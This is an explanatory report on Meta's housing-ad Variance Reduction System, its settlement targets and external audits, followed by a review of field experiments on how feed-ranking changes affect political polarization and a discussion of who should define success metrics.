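"Variance" in the settlement doesn't have its usual statistical meaning. If $E_g$ is group $g$'s share of the eligible audience and $D_g$ is its share of the impressions the advertisement received, then

$$\text{Variance}=\frac12\sum_g\lvert E_g-D_g\rvert$$

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men get 40% of the impressions and women get 60%. Each group's share of impressions differs from its share of the audience by 10 percentage points. The variance is half the sum of these two differences, or 10%. This is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

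Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for estimated race. It takes sex from users' profiles. It estimates race from surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and sorts users into four groups (African American, Hispanic, white and other).

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The eligible shares weight each person by the number of advertisements they saw in that period. Suppose 100 men and 100 women fit the criteria, and each man saw 100 advertisements while each woman saw 300. Women's eligible share is then 75%, and a housing advertisement shown to women 75% of the time therefore has a variance of zero.

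One argument for this baseline is that comparing housing advertisements with all the advertisements these people see isolates what the software does differently for housing. But it sets a lower target for showing housing advertisements to people who rarely open Facebook, although they may need a flat just as much.

The targets set the percentage of housing advertisements that must stay within a given variance. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) letter to the court, they rise in three steps, the last at the end of 2023. The table shows the first and last steps for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and Meta's results for the first eight months of 2024.

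| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, January–April 2024 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Slightly lower targets applied to the set of all housing advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Those with fewer had no target.

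Meta met every target in the table, but even the final targets allowed nearly one advertisement in five to exceed 10% variance by race. An advertisement within that limit could still be very unfair to a small group. If a racial group makes up 10% of the eligible audience and an advertisement reaches none of its members, the variance can be exactly 10%, which would count as a success. The advertisement would fail the 5% limit, but only 61% of advertisements had to meet that limit.

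### How Meta adjusts the bids

Whenever there is a space to fill on someone's screen, Meta holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. The winner is the one with the highest total value:

$$\text{Total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advertisement. If women have clicked on similar advertisements more often than men, the software will tend to predict a higher rate for women, and the advertisement will win more auctions to be shown to women even though the landlord didn't ask for this.

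The VRS multiplies the bid by a factor that can raise or lower it. Suppose that, for one man, a housing advertisement has a bid of 10, an estimated action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 0.25, and it loses to a shoe advertisement worth 0.28. If men have seen too little of the housing advertisement so far, the system might raise the bid by 20%. The total becomes 0.29, and the man sees the flat instead of the shoes. (These numbers are illustrative, because Meta doesn't publish the real ones.)

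A machine-learning model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the person, which doesn't include their race or sex, and the latest measurement of the advertisement's variance. It has learned from past campaigns which adjustment is more likely to reduce the variance. Meta also adds random noise to the counts for each racial group, to keep anyone from working out an individual's estimated race.

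Advertisers typically set a budget and let Meta bid for them, and Meta doesn't tell them how the system changed their bids or what that cost them.

### What the official reviewer could check

The settlement required an independent reviewer to verify Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice.

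Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2024) recalculated the variance of each housing advertisement from data that Meta had already added up by group. The results matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse also created artificial data to test how Meta selects samples of users and estimates their race, and found that the results depended on the minimum probability required to assign someone to a racial group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% as common practice.

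Guidehouse's June report found that Meta had left out some advertisements labelled as both housing and something else, such as credit, and that a software fault had made some samples of users too small in the first half of January 2024. Guidehouse calculated that Meta would have met its targets even without these errors.

These checks are good evidence that Meta calculated its results correctly, but much weaker evidence that the data it used were accurate. As Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse ran no test advertisements and had no access to Meta's internal data. It also received no information on costs. The settlement let Guidehouse request any further information it believed necessary to verify the targets, and the court could settle disputes over these requests. But the targets don't cover what advertisers pay or how many different people they reach, so Guidehouse would have struggled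 to justify asking for either.

### An outside test

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. Meta applies the VRS when an advertiser declares that an advertisement is about housing, so they ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing and once undeclared. They used six advertisements that the software was likely to deliver unevenly: one for a hair product associated with Black women, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. They couldn't use real housing advertisements because Meta's rules forbid running those undeclared.

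Meta reports the sex of the people who saw an advertisement but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from viewers' regions, which Meta does report. They used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build audiences of 30,000 people, each with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For the race tests, they drew Black voters only from some media regions and white voters only from others.

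Every advertisement ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. Testing six advertisements on three audiences, separately for race and sex, gave 36 pairs.

Without the VRS, the variance was above 10% in all 18 race pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The tests by sex are less informative because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS.

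With the system on, the advertisements also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person was 12.02% higher on average. Because the budget was fixed, these two figures largely reflect the same change. If $20 reaches 1,000 people, each costs 2 cents, and if it reaches only 902, each costs about 2.2 cents. The cost probably rose because the system spends more of the budget on people who would otherwise have been shown a rival's advertisement. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta passes the cost of fairness on to advertisers, and that this also affects users, who see fewer such advertisements.

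They looked more closely at the six pairs for the hair product. In four of them, both groups (for example, both men and women) lost exposure. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other didn't gain a corresponding amount. Six pairs for one product are too few to show how often this happens.

The formula also treats reaching a disadvantaged group too often as just as serious as reaching it too rarely. Without the VRS, the hair product advertisement went mostly to Black users and to women, and the VRS reduced its delivery to both groups.

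Meta has also applied the system to US employment and credit advertisements since October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* by its civil rights executive (Austin, 2023). The settlement did not require this extension, which seems to have had much less effect than the system had on housing advertisements. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of the people who saw it were Black. When they declared it as employment or credit, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no declaration. The variance stayed above 10% for both employment and credit. Meta has not published targets for these categories, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this counts as a failure.

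### How far the outside test can be trusted

The researchers had no access to Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of all their advertisements with the VRS switched on, which gave 42% Black users and 58% white users. This method is somewhat circular because it assumes that the VRS works in order to test whether it does. The matched audience provides a partial check. The researchers' lists were half Black and half white, but Meta matched more of the white voters to real accounts, and the researchers estimated that about 43% of the matched people were Black, close to the 42% baseline. Advertisements for golf and for a Black hair product also reached very similar audiences, which is hard to explain unless something was correcting their delivery.

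The findings on cost are less certain. The researchers showed the two copies of each advertisement to different audiences so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other, but this means one copy may have faced tougher competition from other advertisers. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anything else that Meta does differently with declared housing advertisements would also affect the comparison. The campaigns were small, came from a single state and didn't advertise any housing, so the 12% increase may not hold for a national property company.

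### What the target left out

Apart from these experiments, Imana and colleagues found three ways to meet the settlement's targets without giving more people a chance to see an advertisement.

One way to meet the target is to show an advertisement repeatedly to the same people. Suppose the baseline is half men and half women, and the software shows the advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex gets 100 impressions, so the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen it. Imana and colleagues recommend replacing impressions with reach, which is the number of different people who see an advertisement. The parties had the data to do this, because a platform that records every impression also records which account received it.

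Meta could also meet the target by concentrating on small advertisements. An advertisement with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards the target as one with a million, and 19% of advertisements may exceed the 10% limit for race. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, because Meta publishes spending and impressions for political advertisements but not for housing ones. The largest 19% had 78.9% of the impressions. If the same pattern holds for housing, Meta could meet its target while more than three-quarters of impressions came from advertisements with no limit on their variance. For the 5% limit, which 39% of advertisements may exceed, the largest 39% had 90.3% of the impressions.

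There is no evidence that Meta did this. The Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing advertisements, and Guidehouse's figures suggest larger ones did slightly better than small ones. From May to August 2024, 85.5% of advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions were within the 10% limit for race, compared with 83.8% of those with at least 300. But the first group includes advertisements with 2,000 impressions as well as those with two million, so these figures don't show how the very largest performed. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for advertisements of different sizes.

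The last way is levelling down, which means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off while nobody gains. Suppose an advertisement reaches 600 women and 400 men, once each, and women and men each make up half of the baseline. The variance is 10%. The software could remove it by reaching 500 of each or only 380 of each, and both results are equally good under the settlement. The four pairs in which both groups lost exposure resemble the second result.

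The news app's second claim, which limits the gap between city and country readers to 5 points, has the same flaw. Cutting their scores from 70% and 62% to 64% and 60% would meet the claim while making the app worse for both groups.

To prevent levelling down, Imana and colleagues suggest barring the system from reducing an advertisement's total impressions. A similar rule for reach would be safer, because the system could keep impressions up by showing the advertisement to the same people again.

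### Splitting the budget instead

The loss of reach could be an unavoidable result of making delivery fairer, so Imana and colleagues compared the VRS with a much simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran these without the VRS. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used it.

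In the vast majority of 36 such comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people, whether Black, white, female or male, and the cost per person was lower. One plausible explanation is that the software can still find the people who are cheapest to reach within each group, whereas the VRS keeps changing bids across the whole audience.

The researchers present this as proof that a better system is possible, not as a finished replacement. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach than others. Housing advertisers couldn't split their budgets this way themselves, because Meta doesn't let them target by gender and they rarely know the race of their audience. Meta would have to do it for them, using its own estimates of race, which are less reliable than the voter records in the experiment. Dividing a $20 budget among two sexes and four racial groups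 would also leave only $2.50 per campaign. And setting budgets by race uses people's estimated race more directly than the VRS does, which could be harder to defend to the public even if it served every group better.

A different approach is to let users decide how advertisements are chosen for them. Imana and colleagues raise the possibility of letting people switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit advertisements. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the organisation Upturn, recommends asking users what they want to see and acting on their answers. The settlement included a modest step in this direction, requiring Meta to keep a public library where anyone can search all active housing advertisements. People who are not shown an advertisement can still find it there, but only if they know the library exists.

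### The case for the system

The Justice Department argued that the settlement changed how a large platform distributes advertisements and gave a court the power to enforce the change. In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the department concluded that the system would substantially reduce variance by sex and race, and noted that Meta's advertising had never been under court oversight. It hoped that other companies would follow. Austin argued on Meta's behalf that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving, but that the company couldn't wait for everyone to agree on one when people's access to housing, jobs and credit was at stake.

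The outside test supports the Justice Department's main prediction, at least for race. Going to court would also probably have been worse in the short run. Meta denied discriminating, so the department would have had to win a contested case under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which it had never before used against an algorithm, and Meta could have left its software unchanged in the meantime. The numerical target was imperfect, but it gave outsiders something to test, unlike Meta's voluntary commitments on jobs and credit.

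The benefit to people looking for a home is still unknown. Guidehouse's role was to verify variance, and Imana and colleagues measured variance, reach and cost. Neither set out to measure whether more people from under-served groups applied for homes or got them.

### After June 2026

The court kept its authority over the case only for the term of the settlement, so its oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. There appears to be no public record of an extension, a final report or a decision by Meta to keep or drop the system. Guidehouse's report of October 2024, revised that December, is the latest on the Justice Department's case page. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, a page that federal prosecutors set up for compliance news, last changed in January 2025. Meta promised in December 2023 to post future reports on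 its own page about the system, but that page has not been updated since.

The settlement also barred the department from bringing related lawsuits under the Fair Housing Act. That bar was due to end with Meta's obligations, so the department could in principle now sue over more recent conduct.

A month before the deadline, Meta still required advertisers to label certain advertisements. Under its *Special Ad Categories* rules, updated on 21 May 2026, US advertisers must declare financial products and services, and Meta may reject advertisements without the right category. But Meta could keep the labels and switch off the system behind them without advertisers being able to tell. Outsiders could check by rerunning the 36 paired campaigns that measured the system's effect, which had a combined budget of $1,440.

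## Whether changing what people see changes what they think

It is still unknown whether Meta's changes helped more people find homes, and the news app's claim 4 leaves a similar question open. It requires at least one in five opinion articles to argue against the reader's own side, which assumes that seeing such articles benefits readers or democracy. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption by changing what randomly chosen people see and then asking them about politics.

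Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The average gap was 40 points among the Americans in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment on three platforms. Researchers often give results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers vary. In that experiment, one SD of the gap was 35 points, so a change of 0.1 SD would be about 3.5 points.

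### Opposing views on Twitter and Facebook

Showing people the other side's views can backfire. Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an automated Twitter account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed it became more conservative on policy than a comparison group. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

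Levy (2021) got a more encouraging result on Facebook by inviting users to subscribe to news outlets with opposing political views. Over two months, the invitations reduced affective polarization by about 1 point on the feeling thermometer, or 0.03 SD. They did not detectably change people's political opinions.

Both results could be right, although Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2023) present them as conflicting in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*. Bail and colleagues measured policy positions, while Levy's effect was on feelings, and people can come to dislike their opponents less without agreeing with them more. The studies also showed people different material, and a rival politician's boast may well annoy someone who would read a rival newspaper's report with interest. Claim 4 does not distinguish between these kinds of material,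 so the app could pass with articles of either kind.

### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta did not pay the academics and could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the most direct remedy for an echo chamber in a three-month experiment with 23,377 users. For about half of them, Facebook ranked posts lower in the feed if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's politics.

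| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's politics | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| On the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The share of content from like-minded sources fell by 17.5 percentage points, but only 7 of those points went to sources from the other side. The rest went to sources with no clear leaning. Users also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

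None of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarization, how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims, changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but not an effect four times as large as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. For affective polarization, however, the study could detect a change of about 0.02 SD, so it is good evidence that this remedy had very little effect.

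In another experiment from the same project, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. This substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but again the researchers found no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

A study of Twitter seems to contradict this. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users how each post made them feel about their own political group and the other one. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm made them feel better about their own group and worse about the other than posts from a chronological feed did. But these were brief reactions to posts users had just read, and they may not add up to a lasting change in the general attitudes that Guess and colleagues asked about weeks or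 months into their experiment.

### Hostile posts on X

The Facebook experiments changed whose posts people saw or the order they saw them in, not how hostile the posts were. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted hostility directly. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

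Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded, so the researchers did not need X's help. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that experiments on platforms' features usually require the platform's cooperation, and that platforms rarely give it.

A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and a biased reading of the facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the change.

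The team ran two experiments side by side in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. One moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added hostile posts that matched the user's politics. Both lasted ten days, with no changes to the feed for the first three.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
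| Warmth towards the other party, in points | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using X, in points out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate each change in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in US polarization. These estimates are uncertain, and their confidence intervals range from close to zero to about twice the estimated effect. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, which strengthens the evidence for an effect.

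A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as a 91% cut. This is consistent with Nyhan and colleagues' suggestion that adding polarizing material might do more harm than removing it does good, but the intervals here are too wide to establish that.

The changes in anger did not last until the survey after the experiment. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, although a larger study might have found a small one. All participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political, so the results may not apply to people who follow politics less. The study can't show whether the warmer feelings lasted, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended.

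### Turning X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between its ranked feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to test each feed as X had designed it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study.

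Among those 1,206, people who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on several issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

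Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and less than half as many posts from news organisations. After the experiment, 11.7% of people who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts, so the algorithm still influences what their chronological feed shows. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models the switch to a chronological feed in a similar way. In that model, users' attention spreads more evenly over the political leaders they already repost, but no new leaders appear.

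This is also a plausible explanation for why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook, where people had already spent years with the algorithm, but nobody has run the reverse test there. The people on X who started with the chronological feed had also chosen it themselves, since the ranked feed is the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar differences and got much the same results, but they can't rule out that people who avoid algorithms respond to them differently.

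The direction of the shift may be specific to that time and platform. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever content draws engagement. He says this content was more conservative in this case, but that the algorithm could favour other views elsewhere.

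This is evidence that an unranked page in the news app is not a neutral baseline if readers follow publishers the app once suggested.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested five new ranking algorithms at once, three chosen from entries to a competition they held and two of their own. The study included 9,386 US adults. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension reordered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, except for a control group whose feeds were unchanged. Participants had spent only about three to four months with the new rankings when they took the final survey in January.

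Two of the rankings used software that detects constructive qualities in a post, such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging* ordered posts and comments by the average of six such qualities. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracted points for hostile ones:

$$\text{Score}=B-\tfrac12 M-\tfrac12 T$$

Here $B$ is the average for constructive qualities, $M$ the average for manipulative ones, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and $T$ the average for insults, threats and other abuse. Suppose a well-argued but angry post has $B$, $M$ and $T$ values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and a milder one has 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The angry post comes first under *Uprank Bridging*, with 0.7 against 0.6. The milder post comes first under the other ranking, with 0.5 against 0.2.

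*Diverse Approval* uses bridging-based ranking, which promotes items that appeal to people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, works on a similar principle. In this experiment, a language model predicted on a scale from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and an average Democrat. The post's score was the lower of the two, and only posts scoring at least 3 qualified. A post rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans was therefore excluded, while one rated 3 for both qualified. The researchers did not systematically check these predictions against real people's opinions.

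*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a feed, mostly with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties, such as a post about Texas producing more solar energy than California. *Add News* inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets, which made up to 15% of a user's daily posts.

The table shows effects on polarization and on an index of people's experiences on the platforms, both in standard deviations (SD), and on time spent on X, in minutes a day. A negative number means less polarization, a worse experience or less time on X.

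| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 | +0.32 |

On polarization, only *Add News*, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* and the combined result were statistically significant at the 5% level. The combined effect was a reduction of about 1.5 points in a 40-point gap, or about 4%. Stray and colleagues describe this as reversing two and a half years of rising polarization, which makes the effect sound larger.

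The evidence for it is also fairly thin. The 1.5-point fall on the thermometer alone was not significant at the 5% level. Only the change in the full index, which also measures how comfortable people are with having friends from each party, was significant. The researchers had ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time even if the rankings did nothing. It is somewhat reassuring that all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and that Levy found effects of a similar size, as did Piccardi and colleagues. The evidence that people's experience got worse is statistically much stronger.

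Stray and colleagues report that time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. They conclude that a ranking can do some social good without necessarily hurting a platform's business. However, these totals are almost identical to the ones the study gives for the two *Uprank* rankings alone, and the five separate estimates for X average only 0.13, so the published totals may describe two rankings instead of five. The separate estimates still support the weaker conclusion that some of the rankings increased time on X. *Diverse Approval*, a form of bridging-based ranking, clearly reduced time on X, by about a sixth, and produced no measurable gain in attitudes.

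### When a proxy improves and the goal does not

*Add News* had the largest effect on polarization, but its designers mainly wanted it to increase people's knowledge of the news. Its estimated effect on scores in a quiz about recent headlines was −0.089 SD, which is not distinguishable from zero. It also worsened people's experience the most. The ranking would therefore count as a success if judged by polarization, but not if judged by knowledge or experience.

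The quiz may have been a poor measure of what people learned. Participants saw five headlines, some of them altered, and had to say which were true. The headlines were among the top political stories on Google News, but *Add News* picked articles similar to what each person had already seen. A user who mostly read about football could have learned a lot about the business of football and still done no better on the quiz.

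The drop in polarization doesn't show that balanced news reduces it, either. A quarter of the articles in the pool came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. But the personalisation step did nothing to preserve this balance, so some users may have received news mostly from their own side. The news app's engineers could make the same mistake if they check the diversity of their catalogue instead of the pages users see.

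The experience index is ambiguous too. It covers whether people had a meaningful connection or learned something useful, but also whether they saw something that affected them negatively or was "bad for the world". An accurate report about a war could lower the score even if the reader was glad to have seen it, so a lower score doesn't always mean that a ranking served people badly. However, Stray and colleagues suggest that the score could also have fallen because the new posts displaced ones from accounts people valued.

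Affective polarization is the gap between how people feel about their own side and how they feel about the other, so it falls when they warm to the other side and also when they cool towards their own. In the combined results, each accounted for about half of the estimated change, though neither half was statistically significant by itself. Owners who want readers to respect their opponents more would not count the cooling as progress.

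An average effect near zero can also include a loss for some groups. Across the five rankings, knowledge of the news did not change detectably overall, but it fell by 0.147 SD among participants who were not Democrats. With so many subgroups to compare, this could be a coincidence, but the news app's team would want to check it before a launch.

Such a conflict between outcomes is not unusual. In the field experiment reported in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, using Facebook made people better informed but less happy.

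### Why the effects are small or absent

The results don't fit well with the explanation that the experiments were too short. Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for only a week and found an effect, while three months of changes on Facebook had none. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so their experiment would have captured most of the effect on individuals. However, a short experiment can't undo years of earlier use, including the accounts that people already follow.

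Browser extensions also don't work in phone apps. To join the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, so some may have spent 70% of it with the old ranking. If the effect grew in proportion to use, a change of 1.5 points for someone at that minimum would become 5 points with full coverage, but nobody knows whether it would. Partial coverage also can't explain the absence of effects in the Meta studies, because Meta changed the ranking on its own servers.

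All these experiments changed the feeds of a few people while everything else on the platforms stayed the same. They therefore don't measure any change in what providers produce, or what happens when a user's friends also see calmer feeds and share calmer posts. Stray and colleagues expect these indirect effects to make a platform-wide change more powerful. That is reasonable, but providers may also find ways to exploit a new ranking, and the experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

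Facebook feeds may have contained too little politics for the change to affect attitudes. About 7% of the typical user's feed was political. In the study by Nyhan and colleagues, the changed feed contained about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, so if 7% of those were political, the change removed only three or four political posts a day. By contrast, about a third of what Piccardi's participants saw on X concerned politics or social issues. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that people get information from many other sources, such as television and friends, and that attitudes are hard to change during a heated election.

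The assumption behind the Facebook experiment, that one-sided feeds cause polarization, may also have been wrong. Cutting the share of like-minded posts by a third did not change attitudes, but it also left most of the hostility in place, with uncivil posts falling only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts far down the feed, feelings changed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, promoting constructive posts had a significant effect only when the ranking also demoted hostile ones, although the difference between those two rankings could be due to chance. *Add News* doesn't fit neatly with the idea that hostile posts are the problem, because it didn't target them.

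The experiments support reducing hostility more than increasing variety. If the news app's owners want readers to think better of their opponents, the tone of the articles that fill claim 4's quota may matter more than their number. Either change would probably have only a small effect. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization, mostly one-off exercises whose effects may not last, lowered it by 5.4 points on average. Changing a ranking has a smaller effect on each person but can reach every user every day.

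### Whether polarization is the right outcome

Some critics object to the goal itself, because conflict is part of democracy. Stray and colleagues accept that disagreement is not necessarily harmful, and say they want to make conflict more constructive rather than get rid of it. They are concerned about loyalty to one's own side that turns into hostility to the other, which they link to intolerance, distrust and political violence.

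Other researchers doubt that link. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) asked in their title whether affective polarization undermines democratic norms, and answered "Maybe not". The Prosocial Ranking Challenge can't settle the dispute. Polarization fell and trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but the researchers found no change in support for political violence or in empathy with the other side. This could mean that feelings about parties have little to do with violence, or that the change in feelings was too small to affect it.

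A ranking that demotes hostility can also demote justified anger. The software in *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracts points for moral outrage, defined as anger, disgust or frustration with those who seem to violate the writer's ethical values. A tenant's furious post about a landlord who ignored black mould would lose points. Under critical theory, the news should make room for such anger. Piccardi and colleagues used a narrower test, in which a post needs four of the eight features, but one of the eight is opposition to working with the other party, which can be a principled position.

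Chenyan Jia, a member of Piccardi's team, told Northeastern University that the team was concerned about censorship and so removed nothing from people's feeds. Readers who scroll far enough can still see every post, but a post at the bottom of a feed gets very little exposure. Leaving the ranking alone is not neutral either, because X's algorithm already gives activists more space and news organisations less, and nobody asked users whether they wanted that.

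Measures of polarization also miss some effects that people on all sides might care about. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed users' opinions about a war and a criminal investigation but not their affective polarization. An auditor who measured only polarization would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

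## Deciding what counts as success

Someone has to decide whether a feed's effect on political opinions matters more than its effect on polarization, which baseline is fair to small publishers, and how many lost clicks a more balanced page is worth. Experiments and measurements can't settle these questions, and the people who could decide them would often disagree.

### Who could decide

Usually the company decides, because it has the data and can change the software. One researcher at a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany held that the operator has to make the final trade-offs, ideally in agreement with the other parties (Bauer, Said and Zangerle, *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*). But the company earns money from the result, which gives it a reason to choose a limit it already meets. Within the company, the decision may fall to a few engineers with a deadline. Burke and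 colleagues cite research in which practitioners had little opportunity to consult widely, even when they thought it would be valuable.

A regulator can force a company to act and is answerable, at least indirectly, to voters. Regulation works best when the law already defines the harm, as it does for racial discrimination in housing. It is more dangerous for political news, because a government that can set how much of each opinion people see has power over its critics. A regulator could more safely require the company to publish its limit, the reason for it and the results.

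Editors know a lot about what makes a story important. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes how journalists at Swedish Radio label whether a story serves the broadcaster's public service goals. That is reasonable within one organisation, but publishers on the news app compete for places, so editors labelling their own stories would be tempted to call them all important.

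The people who suffer a harm can usually describe it best. Bauer and colleagues mention researchers who interviewed musicians before choosing to study how much exposure women get. Burke and colleagues suggest interviewing people until new participants raise no new values or goals, then asking each group whether the proposed measure distinguishes good results from bad ones. But interviews can't resolve conflicts between groups. For example, small and large publishers will both want the top of the page.

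A panel of citizens can represent people who never use the app but are affected by how its readers vote. Panel members have less at stake than publishers and know less about news and software.

The news app's owners would therefore do better to divide the work. Small publishers and country readers can say what the harm is and whether a measure captures it. A citizen panel can choose the minimum share of opposing arguments, since that choice affects more people than the app's readers. The owners then have to publicly accept what they give up to meet these goals, and someone outside the company should check the results.

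### Asking citizens what news is worth

Meese and Herbertson propose a way to collect citizens' judgements on a large scale. They start with every article that the Australian site News.com.au publishes in a month and use only what any visitor can see, such as the headline, picture, author and date. Software then measures the prominence of the people or things each headline names by counting views of their Wikipedia pages. It also estimates how emotional the wording is, how unusual the combination of words is and how much the headline resembles clickbait.

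The software groups articles with similar features, and the researchers draw a sample from across the groups. Each member of a nationally representative panel reads a short description of the public interest and rates a random set of the sampled articles on personal interest, public interest and narrower aspects of public value. Panel members also answer questions about their backgrounds and their attitudes to news and public life. A model then learns how the ratings relate to the features and predicts scores for articles that nobody has rated. A recommender could weight articles by these scores when it re-ranks a page.

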